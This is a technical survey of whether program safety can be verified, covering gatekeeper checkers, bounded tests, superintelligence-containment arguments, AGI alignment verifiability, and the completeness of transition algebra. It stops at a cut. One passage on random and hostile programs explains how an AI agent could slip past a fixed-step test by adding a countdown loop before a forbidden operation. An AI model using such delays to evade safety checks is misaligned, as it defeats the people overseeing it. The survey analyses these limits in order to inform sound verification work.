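In practice, gatekeepers often stop programs after a fixed number of steps, T. Whether a program misbehaves within T steps is decidable by running it for T steps in a sandbox. A checker that reads the code may reach the answer much sooner, for example when the program contains no payment instruction. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than the sandbox on every program.

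Let D be a checker that always gives the correct answer. Build a program d that contains D and the number T, and does the following:

1. Run D on d itself, with the limit T.
2. If D's verdict is "safe", perform the forbidden operation.
3. If D's verdict is "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

If d gets a verdict from D with a few steps to spare, that verdict is wrong, whichever it is. Since D is always correct, D must run too long for d to finish simulating it within T steps. If simulating each step of D takes at most a constant number of steps, D takes at least a fixed fraction of T steps. Yet d is short, because writing down T takes only about log₂ T bits, or 20 bits for a limit of a million steps.

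Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right about its own d every time, and used one step more than the limit. The other seven were wrong every time. They included checkers that ran the program for half the limit, searched its text for the forbidden operation, or always answered "unsafe".

Safety is decidable for a program with limited memory. A program with m bits of memory, counting its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. After 2ᵐ steps, it has either stopped or repeated a state, so if it hasn't reached an unsafe state by then, it never will. But running the program for that many steps may take far too long. With 64 bits and a billion steps per second, 2⁶⁴ steps take about 585 years.

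Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker for programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits of memory itself, less a constant that depends on the checker's length. Otherwise some m-bit program could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle also comes close to saying that some m-bit programs force every checker to take about 2ᵐ steps, but the proof doesn't show this. It applies to a *step limit* of 2ᵐ, and the program d that defeats the checker has to run the checker, which may take much more than m bits of memory. An exponential lower bound for programs that fit in m bits would also show that P differs from PSPACE, which this kind of argument doesn't do.

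Symbolic model checking can give the answer much faster in practice. The joint state of the five capped payment agents took 60 bits to represent, but a short invariant covered all their joint states.

### A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program

The impossibility results ask for a gatekeeper that admits *all* safe programs and no others. Pérez-Acle points out that few gatekeepers need to do this. Let O be the set of programs that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit, and let P be the set of all safe programs. The gatekeeper does its job if it admits a set A with

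O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper may accept or reject safe programs outside O. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A contains O and is contained in P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be recursively enumerable.

Suppose a company has to admit every program that pays only by calling one approved function, which makes no payment when t is 0. A syntax check can recognise these programs if the language gives them no other way to pay and no access to the counters. One proof with the invariant t + p = a then covers them all, even any that run the Goldbach search or simulate a Turing machine, because the proof doesn't depend on what else the program does.

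Several existing systems work similarly. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. With *proof-carrying code*, each program must come with a certificate, so the gatekeeper only has to check it. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits how long each one can run by charging for computation.

The remedy fails if the duties are too broad. Suppose the company promises to admit every safe program that one customer submits. Even if this is its only duty, no checkable set A satisfies it, because the customer may submit any safe program. A randomised checker doesn't help either. If it gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least 2/3, we could calculate the probability of each verdict more and more precisely until one exceeded 1/2. This procedure would deterministically decide whether any given program is safe,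 but that problem is undecidable.

A simple list can also reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested every finite model with three, four or five states and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation, reachable or not. This rule admitted no unsafe models, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Model checking would have classified all of them correctly.

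### Random programs and hostile ones

To estimate how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple register machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 4,096, and passed it if it hadn't misbehaved by then.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those reached an unsafe state almost at once. The median was between step 2 and step 6, depending on program length. At 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs, a 16-step test passed 2.9%, and a 32-step test passed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

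Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions with two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program reached an unsafe state by step 6. Methods that give a verdict only on sound evidence correctly classified 98.2% of the programs as safe or unsafe and gave no verdict on the rest.

Confidentiality was harder to test. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs at a given length. All the programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, the program had published more of the sequence for one secret than for the other.

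Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This seems right for random programs, although the error rates leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle couldn't establish, and these are the most likely to be difficult. Random instructions are also a poor guide to what an AI agent would write. An agent could get past a bounded test without self-reference by adding a loop that counts to a large number before the forbidden operation. In Pérez-Acle's version, a countdown from d delays the operation until step 2d + 3, so any fixed test fails if d is large enough.

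A hostile author has much less to gain against a checker that admits only programs with a sound safety certificate. The program q is safe, but the proof system cannot prove it, so the checker does not admit q. The danger lies with checkers that must always answer, and quickly, because they can admit an unsafe program.

### What other impossibility results mean by "safe"

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues introduced the program that simulates a Turing machine and does harm if the machine halts. They argued that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, because no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program on that input will harm people. They assumed that a superintelligence can run any program and that harm is one explicit operation in its language.

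*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers only have to predict the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is feasible, but many current agents write and run code in general-purpose languages, so for them the assumption by Alfonseca and colleagues is fairly realistic.

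Their definition of containment is easier to question, because it requires a strategy to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gatekeeper has a duty to admit every safe program, which is the hardest case. A strategy that stops every harmful program but also blocks some harmless ones doesn't count as containment, though it would protect people just as well. If harm is a single explicit operation, the surrounding software can block that operation when the program reaches it, without predicting anything, as the payment agent's software blocks a payment when t is 0. Real harm is rarely so easy to recognise, but the difficulty then is defining harm, which has little to do with the halting problem.

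Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and *human-level* if it can solve every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

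The proof for safety uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system answers "harmless", the program enters a harmful state, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system can't answer "harmless", because the answer would then be false, so the program is harmless. People who trust the system can prove this by following the same argument, but the system can never give the right answer. The result assumes that the system always finishes and doesn't enter harmful states itself.

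The method also applies to reachability in finite graphs, where a short program describes which points connect to which. For any size T, there is a graph of that size in which the target is unreachable. A person who trusts the system can give a short proof of this, but the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps.

The human's advantage in these examples is an extra premise, that the system is accurate, which is only as reliable as the reasons for trusting the system. Another AI system could adopt the same premise and solve the same instance, so the result separates a system from any outsider who rightly trusts it, human or not. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from the older claim, associated with John Lucas and Roger Penrose, that Gödel's theorem makes human minds superior to machines.

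Panigrahy and Sharan have also changed their terminology. When they first presented the result, in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level one "AGI". Accuracy is different from the harmlessness that the title might lead a reader to expect, since a system that never makes a false claim can still do damage, and one that occasionally makes a mistake about a graph may be harmless.

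Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no method of verifying a general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For programs with unlimited inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. For finite systems, it relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem and on the PSPACE-hardness of some individual cases. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that those cases allow no sub-exponential method if P differs from PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

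In this paper, safety can be any property of a program's input-output function that some functions have and others lack, such as returning an even number on input 3. This broad definition still doesn't cover the payment agent. If the correct and faulty agents run as programs that never halt, both compute a function with no outputs, so no property of this kind can distinguish them. Counting the agent's actions as outputs could fix this. The definition also obscures the difference between safety and its violation, because Rice's theorem shows only that both are undecidable.

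Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, and applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to a guarantee that covers all possible finite hardware. A company that runs its agent on particular machines may not need that guarantee. The three-way conflict also disappears if the verifier is allowed to abstain. The certificate for the payment agent is sound and takes moments to check, and it isn't meant to cover other programs.

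The paper's other main claim is about AI systems that rewrite themselves. For certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. From this Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That doesn't follow, because a problem that can't be solved in general can still have easy cases. For example, a payment agent might rewrite its invoice-matching code every night but be unable to alter the counters or the software that refuses payments when t is 0. Its behaviour may never stop changing, yet t + p = a certifies every version in advance. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid the theorem, but counts this as a loss of generality.

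## Transition algebra: a complete proof system whose rules can have infinitely many premises

Every sound system with checkable proofs fails to prove some safe program safe, but this limit does not apply if proofs can be infinite. Hashimoto and colleagues allow infinite proofs in *transition algebra*, which adds steps and the star to first-order logic. One of its rules has infinitely many premises, one for each natural number. With that rule, the system proves everything that follows from any set of assumptions, provided the language has only countably many symbols. They designed the logic partly as a foundation for Maude, a language for describing systems with equations and transition rules and running those descriptions.

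### Sorts, labels and actions

In transition algebra, elements belong to separate collections called *sorts*. For the payment agent, one sort contains numbers and another contains states. The function symbol ⟨a, t, p⟩ takes three numbers and returns a state. A sort can be empty, like a sort for invoices in a company that has none.

*Labels* name the basic kinds of step, here approve and pay. Users combine labels into *actions* with the same operations as in PDL: one action after another, a choice between two actions, and the star. If Step is short for approve ∪ pay, then the sentence Step∗(x, y) means, in every model, that a finite chain of steps leads from x to y. PDL describes states only through yes-or-no facts, but transition algebra also has equations and quantifiers, so it can compare counters that have no upper bound.

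Two axioms describe the payment agent's steps:

- approve(x, y) holds exactly when there are numbers a, t and p such that x = ⟨a, t, p⟩ and y = ⟨a + 1, t + 1, p⟩.
- pay(x, y) holds exactly when there are numbers a, t and p such that x = ⟨a, t + 1, p⟩ and y = ⟨a, t, p + 1⟩.

The second axiom needs no separate condition that an unused approval exists, because a number of the form t + 1 is never 0. The words "exactly when" are essential. If the axioms had only "if", some models would contain extra steps, including one straight from the start to an unsafe state. The safety claim is

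for all a, t and p: if Step∗(⟨0, 0, 0⟩, ⟨a, t, p⟩), then p ≤ a.

### What the star can pin down

Let Next(x, y) mean that y = x + 1. The sentence

∀x Next∗(0, x)

means that adding 1 finitely many times leads from 0 to every number. No model of it contains c, the number greater than every ordinary one. Add the axioms that 0 is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors, and the only model left is the ordinary whole numbers, apart from copies with other names. The star also gives a definition of order, since p ≤ a means the same as Next∗(p, a).

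In a 2025 talk on the logic, Hashimoto and colleagues posed a puzzle that leads to a definition of finiteness. It concerns a step relation in which every element has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, so the elements form cycles and lines that are endless in both directions. The puzzle also requires that every element lead to every other element in finitely many steps. This excludes separate pieces, because no steps connect them, and it excludes an endless line, because nothing on the line leads backwards. The relation must therefore be a single finite cycle or have no elements at all. The elements of any nonempty finite set can be arranged in a cycle, so a set is finite exactly when some relation on it meets these conditions. A second version of the puzzle requires only that one of any two elements lead to the other, which also allows a single endless line.

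Hashimoto and Găină prove that axioms can also determine any structure, including uncountable ones, up to a renaming of its elements, if one may add enough new symbols. For a set as large as the real numbers, they treat each element as an infinite list of yes-or-no answers, one for each natural number. The star fixes the natural numbers, and one more axiom makes any two elements with the same answers equal, so the set can't contain an unnamed element.

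Their theorem assumes two things beyond ZFC: the generalised continuum hypothesis, which fixes the sizes of infinite sets, and the absence of inaccessible cardinals. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot refute either assumption. The result that *every* form of compactness fails in transition algebra depends on the same assumptions, but the failure of ordinary compactness does not.

### Two rules for the star

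Write Γ for the premises and Γ ⊢ φ for "φ has a derivation from Γ". For any action α, αⁿ means α repeated exactly n times, and α⁰ means staying in place. Two rules govern the star:

- **StarI** introduces it. From Γ ⊢ αⁿ(x, y) for some particular n, infer Γ ⊢ α∗(x, y).
- **StarE** uses it. Suppose Γ ⊢ α∗(x, y), and suppose that for *every* n, adding αⁿ(x, y) to Γ gives a derivation of φ. Then infer Γ ⊢ φ.

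StarI has one premise, so proofs that something *can* happen stay finite. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a mathematician repeatedly puts a coin in a vending machine, takes a coffee and outputs a theorem. They prove that the mathematician and machine together can output a theorem and return to their starting state, with any number of internal exchanges before and after the output. The proof uses StarI with n = 2 before the theorem, for the exchanges of coin and coffee, and with n = 0 after it.

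Proving a safety claim requires StarE. For the payment agent, let a, t and p be new names for three arbitrary numbers, and assume Step∗(⟨0, 0, 0⟩, ⟨a, t, p⟩). The goal is to prove p ≤ a. The first three premises of StarE are as follows.

- **n = 0.** The agent has taken no step, so ⟨a, t, p⟩ = ⟨0, 0, 0⟩. Then p and a are both 0, and p ≤ a.
- **n = 1.** The step was "approve" or "pay", and a rule for ∪ splits the proof into these cases. "Approve" gives ⟨1, 1, 0⟩, where 0 ≤ 1. "Pay" would require 0 = t + 1 for some t, which contradicts the axioms for numbers, and anything follows from a contradiction.
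- **n = 2.** A rule for composition introduces a name z for the state between the two steps. As before, z must be ⟨1, 1, 0⟩. Another approval gives ⟨2, 2, 0⟩ and a payment gives ⟨1, 0, 1⟩, and p ≤ a in both.

The premise for n = 100 has 51 possible final states, and there are infinitely many premises. Each premise has a finite derivation, but StarE combines all of these derivations into one infinite derivation of p ≤ a.

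This derivation never uses t + p = a. It handles each run length separately, so it doesn't need a single condition that covers them all. *Executable Specifications in Transition Algebra* (Riesco, Găină and Ţuţu, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for a simpler fragment of the logic. It shows completeness without the *cut* rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it, and concludes that users can prove properties without having to discover intermediate results. But the fragment keeps a rule for the star with infinitely many premises, and that rule replaces the invariant that a finite proof would use.

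The system of Hashimoto and colleagues has no finite derivation of the payment agent's safety claim. StarE is the only rule that relies on the star including *only* finite chains. The other rules remain sound even if we interpret Step∗ as relating every state to every state. Under that interpretation, the start leads to ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ and the safety claim is false, so the other rules alone cannot prove it. Any derivation must therefore use StarE, which has infinitely many premises.

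We can recover the payment agent's four-line certificate by adding an induction rule like PDL's: if a condition holds at x and every α-step preserves it, then it holds at every y with α∗(x, y). This rule adds no new theorems, since StarE can replace each use of it, with the premise for each n proved by applying the step test n times. But the induction rule needs only two premises instead of infinitely many, so the payment agent has a finite proof with t + p = a as the condition.

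### Why no finitary system is enough

Induction and similar finitary rules cannot replace StarE. They cannot cover all proofs from infinite sets of premises, because compactness fails, as it does for PDL. PDL still has finitary systems that prove every individual valid sentence, meaning every sentence true in all models. Transition algebra has no such system, because the star can specify arithmetic exactly, as in Avron's result.

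Let N be a single sentence combining the axioms for numbers, including ∀x Next∗(0, x) and the usual equations for addition and multiplication. The ordinary whole numbers are its only model, so "if N, then θ" is valid exactly when the arithmetical sentence θ is true. A sound finitary system that proved every valid sentence would therefore let an algorithm list all arithmetical truths, which is impossible.

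Replacing StarE with finitely checkable rules therefore always loses some valid sentences, however clever the rules are.

A statement is Π¹₁ if it has the form "for every set X of natural numbers, ψ(X)", where the quantifiers in ψ range only over numbers. Validity in transition algebra is *Π¹₁-complete*, which means that it can be stated in this form and is at least as hard as every other Π¹₁ question, because they all reduce to it.

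Validity is Π¹₁ because a sentence that fails in some model also fails in a countable one. A set of numbers can encode a countable model, along with the truth value of every sentence about it, so "true in all models" becomes a claim about all sets of numbers. To reduce a Π¹₁ statement "for every set X of numbers, ψ(X)" to validity, let N be a sentence that characterizes the natural numbers, and add a new function symbol f from numbers to numbers. Let X be the set of numbers that f sends to 0. Then "if N, then ψ(X)" is valid exactly when ψ holds for every set X.

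The same argument applies to *first-order dynamic logic*, which extends PDL with quantifiers and with assignments such as x := x + 1. Validity there is Π¹₁-complete too, so even with Cook's oracle, which supplies every truth of arithmetic, no algorithm could list the valid sentences. The safety of a single program is a much simpler question, because it has the form "for every n, the program is safe after n steps". The extra difficulty comes from claims about all models of arbitrary axioms.

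### Infinite proofs before transition algebra

Logicians had studied infinite proofs for decades. The star abbreviates an infinite "or", since α∗(x, y) means "α⁰(x, y) or α¹(x, y) or α²(x, y) or …". *Infinitary logic* lets us write such sentences out in full. In the 1960s Carol Karp proved a completeness theorem for the version with countably long "and" and "or", using a rule with countably many premises.

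Hashimoto and colleagues use a method called *forcing*. According to *Finite refutations in countably additive quantum probability* (2026), Paul Cohen created it for set theory in 1963, Abraham Robinson brought it into model theory in 1971, and Jon Barwise extended it to infinitary logic. Jerome Keisler gave another version in 1973, which he saw as restating earlier work by Rasiowa and Sikorski in terms of ordinary models.

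Sentences in transition algebra are finite, but its proof rules can have infinitely many premises. The logic also allows empty sorts, which makes completeness harder to prove. Hashimoto and colleagues knew of no earlier completeness theorem that allowed empty sorts, even for many-sorted first-order logic without the star.

The usual rules of reasoning can be unsound when a sort is empty, meaning it has no elements. Suppose every invoice has a flag that is either true or false, and an axiom makes each flag equal to its opposite. The usual rules would take an arbitrary invoice x and derive "true = false". But the axiom holds in a company with no invoices, where true and false are still different. The rules of transition algebra therefore track which names are available at each point in a proof. A proof that uses the name x establishes its conclusion only for languages that contain x.

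### Why the usual completeness proof breaks down

Completeness means that if φ has no derivation from Γ, then some model makes Γ true and φ false. To prove this, it is enough to show that every *consistent* set of sentences has a model, where a set is consistent if no contradiction can be derived from it. Leon Henkin's standard method adds infinitely many new constants to name examples for sentences that begin with "there exists". It then goes through all the sentences in turn, adds each one that keeps the set consistent, and builds a model out of the constants.

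Because of the star, the final stage can produce an inconsistent set. If we start with the sentence α∗(x, y) and then add "not α⁰(x, y)", "not α¹(x, y)" and so on, the set is consistent after every addition, but the union of all these sets is not. This could not happen if every proof were finite, because a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences and would already have appeared at some earlier stage.

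Adding Henkin's constants can also make a consistent set of axioms inconsistent. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with sorts numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and two names c and d in sort 0. One axiom is α∗(c, d), which means that some finite number of steps leads from c to d. For each n, another axiom states that if sort n has any elements, then d is *not* exactly n steps from c. These axioms have a model in which d is three steps from c and sort 3 is empty. But if we add a constant to every sort, no sort is empty, so no number of steps can lead from c to d, which contradicts α∗(c, d).

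### The forcing proof

Forcing builds a model gradually from partial descriptions, called *conditions*. A condition p consists of the original language extended by finitely many new constants, together with a consistent set Γₚ of sentences. A condition q *extends* p if it includes all of p's constants and sentences.

The next ingredient is a relation between conditions and sentences, "p forces φ", which means roughly that p already settles φ as true with all the details filled in:

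- p forces a basic sentence, such as x = y or approve(x, y), if it belongs to Γₚ.
- p forces "φ or ψ" if it forces φ or forces ψ.
- p forces "there is an x with φ(x)" if it forces φ(s) for some name s.
- p forces α∗(x, y) if it forces αⁿ(x, y) for some *particular* n.
- p forces "not φ" if no extension of p forces φ.

A condition may contain α∗(x, y) without forcing it, because it may not fix the number n of α-steps from x to y. The central theorem is that φ has a derivation from Γₚ exactly when every extension of the condition p has a further extension that forces φ.

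The argument for the star depends on StarE. Suppose α∗(x, y) can be derived from Γₚ, and let q be any extension of p. If adding αⁿ(x, y) to q led to a contradiction for every n, StarE would give a contradiction from q alone. Conditions are consistent, so for some n we can add αⁿ(x, y) to q and stay consistent. A similar argument for "there exists" lets us add one new constant, but only when something of that sort has to exist, so forcing doesn't fill sorts that should stay empty.

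The rest of the proof has four steps.

1. **List the sentences.** A countable language has only countably many sentences, even with the new constants. Arrange them so that every sentence gets a turn at some finite stage.
2. **Build a chain of conditions.** Start with a condition p₀. At each stage, take the next sentence ψ and ask whether any extension of the current condition forces it. If so, move to such an extension. If not, stay put, since the current condition already forces "not ψ". The conditions in this chain, together with everything they extend, form a *generic set*.
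3. **Read off a model.** Its elements are the names in the generic set, and two names stand for the same element if some condition in the set forces them to be equal. A basic step holds if some condition forces it. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that any sentence is true in this *generic model* exactly when some condition in the set forces it. In particular, α∗(x, y) is true only if αⁿ(x, y) is true for some n, so the star has its real meaning.
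4. **Conclude completeness.** If φ has no derivation from Γ, then Γ together with "not φ" is consistent. Use it as p₀. The generic model makes Γ true and φ false, so φ does not follow from Γ.

In the example with the numbered sorts, the chain can rule out finitely many distances between c and d before the stage that handles α∗(c, d). That stage must fix a particular distance, say 3. From then on, no condition in the chain contains a constant of sort 3, and the sort stays empty in the generic model.

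The restriction to countable languages is necessary. Take the axioms for numbers, including ∀x Next∗(0, x), and add uncountably many constants with axioms that make them all different. These axioms have no model, because there are only countably many ordinary numbers. But any countable selection of the constants can name different numbers, so every countable part of the axioms has a model. A derivation whose rules have at most countably many premises uses only countably many axioms, so it cannot reach a contradiction, even though one follows from the full set. The restriction does not limit verification, since anything a person or computer writes down uses a countable language.

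### Rules for constructed data and finite sets

Engineers often care only about models in which every element has a name, or in which certain sorts are finite. For each restriction, Hashimoto and Găină add a rule that can have infinitely many premises.

The rule CB (for "constructor-based") applies to data built with basic operations called *constructors*. The constructors for numbers are 0 and "add 1", and those for lists are the empty list and "add an item". To prove ψ for all numbers, CB requires separate proofs of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. For lists, it requires one proof for each length, with the items left arbitrary.

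CB gives a second way to prove the payment agent safe. If *start*, "approve" and "pay" are the constructors of states, as in the earlier account of generated models, CB requires one proof for each name. There are 2ⁿ names with n operations, so CB divides the work more finely than StarE does.

The rule FN applies to sorts that are meant to be finite. If, for every n, ψ can be derived from Γ and the extra premise that such a sort has at most n elements, FN lets us infer ψ from Γ alone. For example, if a function from a finite set to itself never sends two elements to the same element, every element is the image of some element. For each fixed n, a proof can go through the cases, and FN combines the results. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a complete finitary system for finite structures, but FN makes a complete system possible by allowing infinitely many premises. If infinitely many sorts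 are meant to be finite, FN needs uncountably many premises, one for each way of assigning a limit to each of these sorts.

Hashimoto and Găină prove that these additions are complete, using an *omitting types theorem*. A *type* is a set of formulas that describes a possible element, such as

x ≠ 0, x ≠ 1, x ≠ 2, …

which describes a number without an ordinary name. A model *omits* the type if none of its elements fits the description. For countable languages, the theorem guarantees a model that omits the type unless some finite description, consistent with the axioms, implies every formula in it. Leon Henkin and Steven Orey proved the original versions in the 1950s. Hashimoto and Găină prove theirs by forcing, so it covers the star and empty sorts. Their construction goes through the constants one at a time and makes sure that each one breaks some formula in the type.

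Suppose a finite description δ(x) implied that x differs from 0, 1, 2 and every other named number. Then δ(0) would imply 0 ≠ 0, so the axioms would refute δ(0), and likewise δ(1), δ(2) and so on. By CB, these refutations prove that nothing satisfies δ. So no consistent description implies the whole type, and a model without unnamed numbers exists. The argument for FN is similar, with "there are at least n elements" for every n in place of the type.

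### An infinite derivation is not a certificate

A derivation with StarE generally isn't a certificate, since a checker that went through its premises would never finish.

The existence of such a derivation can mean little in practice, as the Goldbach program shows. This program misbehaves only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. To derive its safety with StarE, one needs a proof for each n that the program has not misbehaved after n steps, and running the program for n steps supplies that proof. All these proofs exist exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and StarE then combines them into a derivation. The derivation therefore exists exactly when the program is safe, but it amounts to a record of testing the program forever.

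The same is true of any program with finitely many possible next states at each step. The program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC has a derivation of its safety if ZFC is consistent. So does q, the program that defeats a given rulebook. The theorems about those programs still hold, because they cover only proofs that an algorithm can check.

An algorithm can write out these derivations one premise after another. For the Goldbach program, it would simulate each run. But to trust all of the algorithm's output in advance, a checker would need to know that no simulated run ever misbehaves, which is the original question. For the payment agent, the equation t + p = a shows that no run misbehaves, whatever n is. A finite description of an infinite derivation helps only if it includes a similar reason why every premise succeeds.

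The forcing construction doesn't provide a method of finding proofs either. Each stage depends on whether some extension of the current condition forces the next sentence ψ. By the central theorem, this is true exactly when "not ψ" has no derivation from the current condition. No algorithm can decide this in general, and because validity is Π¹₁-complete, even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough. The construction shows that a suitable chain of conditions exists, but a computer can't carry it out.

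The completeness theorem shows that transition algebra's rules are enough to prove every true claim, provided a proof may have infinitely many premises. Cook's theorem similarly showed that Hoare logic needs no more rules about programs, provided an oracle supplies the facts about numbers. When a finitary system for transition algebra can't prove a true claim, it lacks only a finite way to cover all the cases of StarE.

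### What the software proves

The group has also developed a prover, TATP. According to a grant report in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, the plan at the end of the project's first year was to give the prover tactics based on the logic's proof rules, which users could combine into larger proof strategies, and to have a prototype in fiscal year 2024. Riesco and colleagues had presented a prototype by October 2025, but it works mainly by rewriting.

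TATP runs inside SpeX, an environment written in Maude that can host many specification languages, including ones for biological processes and cryptographic protocols. In the 2025 talk, Hashimoto and colleagues explain that each language has its own processor. SpeX passes the user's text to that processor, which parses it, carries out the commands and returns the results. The processor for transition algebra accepts specifications such as that of the institute with the coffee machine.

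TATP works with *Horn clauses*, which have the form "this equation or step holds if these conditions hold". Its three main functions are to simplify expressions by rewriting them with equations, check whether an action leads from one given state to another, and solve queries that contain unknowns. For queries it uses *narrowing*, which works like rewriting but also fills in the unknowns. When it meets α∗(x, y), it uses the rule StarI, replacing the star with a particular number of repetitions and trying to prove αⁿ(x, y). The proof system for Horn clauses also includes the rule with infinitely many premises, but these searches never need it, because a path from one state to another always has a finite proof.

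The payment agent needs two clauses for such a search:

- approve(⟨a, t, p⟩, ⟨a + 1, t + 1, p⟩)
- pay(⟨a, t + 1, p⟩, ⟨a, t, p + 1⟩)

In an unsafe state, p exceeds a, so p = a + k + 1 for some k. A user could therefore ask for values of a, t and k such that

Step∗(⟨0, 0, 0⟩, ⟨a, t, a + k + 1⟩).

For the faulty agent, which forgets to use up approvals, n = 3 gives the answer a = 1, t = 1 and k = 0, which is the run of one approval and two payments. For the correct agent, the search would try one n after another without success. Even a complete search would not prove the safety claim from these clauses, because they specify which steps exist but don't rule out others.

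TATP ensures that its search terminates by limiting the number of steps and conditions, according to slides in the proceedings edited by Badia, Găină and Kowalski (2026), *Workshop on Logic, Algebra and Category Theory*. Even with low limits, narrowing can produce too many possibilities to search. Users can instead tell TATP which clauses to try at each stage. This shrinks the search, but it is no longer fully automatic and may miss a solution. If the search fails, TATP returns the unfinished attempts so users can change the list of clauses.

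Riesco and colleagues prove that rewriting finds every path that follows from the clauses, under two conditions. Applying the equations in a different order must not change the final result, and simplifying a state must not remove any of its possible steps. Narrowing also requires the simplifications to terminate. These guarantees assume an unlimited search and concern paths that exist, so TATP, as presented in 2025, is a tool for finding violations rather than for proving that there are none.

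Găină, Ţuţu and Riesco had already developed a different method that can prove safety with a finite proof. It applies to systems in which axioms explicitly describe the reachable states, and they implemented it in CITP, a prover that supports induction on how data is constructed. For the payment agent, such axioms would define the start state as reachable, along with every state one step from a reachable state. Induction then requires a proof of t + p = a for the start state and for each kind of step, instead of a separate proof for every n.

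## Cyclic proofs and other finite descriptions of infinite proofs

A program or a graph can describe an infinite proof in finitely many symbols. The description is a certificate only if an algorithm can check that it describes a correct proof. A computer can do this check routinely for some kinds of description, but for others the check is at least as hard as settling the original claim.

### The ω-rule and proofs that a program can generate

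For whole numbers, the rule CB amounts to the *ω-rule* (omega-rule), which logicians have studied since the 1930s:

from A(0), A(1), A(2), … infer "A(x) for all x".

If the claim is that a program never performs the forbidden operation, a few lines of code can prove premise n by running the program for n steps. As with StarE and the Goldbach program, checking that this code never fails means checking that the program is safe.

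Claims with more quantifiers seem to need more than a simulation, but in 1959 Joseph Shoenfield proved that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in which an algorithm supplies the premises each time the ω-rule is used. If the ω-rule has no restrictions, every true sentence has a proof because a "for all" claim follows from proofs of all its instances, and a "there exists" claim follows from one true instance. This argument does not show that an algorithm can generate the proof, because the algorithm would have to pick out true instances, and no algorithm can do that in general.

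Frittaion (2021) proves this in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule* with a search method that goes back to Kurt Schütte. The search builds a tree from the claim. At "for every n", the tree splits into one branch for each n. At "there is an m", the search tries m = 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. A branch ends when it reaches a true equation. For the claim "for every n there is an m with m = n + n", the branch for n = 3 ends at the seventh attempt, m = 6. Every branch ends, but there is no maximum length. For the false claim "for every n there is an m with n = m + m", the branch for n = 1 continues forever.

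The same code builds the tree whether the claim is true or false. The claim is true exactly when the tree has no infinite branch, and in that case the tree is a proof. Shoenfield's theorem therefore gives every true claim a finite description of a proof, but a reader must still prove that no branch is infinite.

Frittaion also shows that recognising a correct description is Π¹₁-complete, like validity in transition algebra. The problem is this hard even for proofs of "x = x for all x", which Frittaion makes artificially long by nesting uses of the ω-rule inside one another. The difficulty is in determining whether the nesting comes to an end, which no algorithm can decide in general. The result still holds if the code is *primitive recursive*, which means roughly that each loop has a fixed number of passes before it starts, so the code always halts.

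### Ever stronger theories

No sound system A can prove that the program q built from it is safe, but a system that assumes A's soundness can. In 1939 Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, asked how far one can get by repeating this kind of extension. In modern terms, let T(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let T(n + 1) add to T(n) every sentence of the form

if T(n) proves φ, then φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", this sentence means that T(n) is consistent. The theory T(ω) combines T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. *Ordinals* extend counting beyond the whole numbers, and ω is the first ordinal after all of them. T(ω + 1) adds the same kind of sentence about T(ω).

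Turing proved that every true claim of the form "for all n, a checkable fact holds" has a proof in T(ω + 1). The safety claim of any program has this form. The theorem does not contradict the result that every sound system misses some safe program, because "T(ω + 1)" can refer to many different theories. Stating that T(ω) is consistent requires a program that lists the theories in it, and two programs can list the same theories but lead to different versions of T(ω + 1).

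Here is how to choose a listing program that yields a proof of Goldbach's conjecture:

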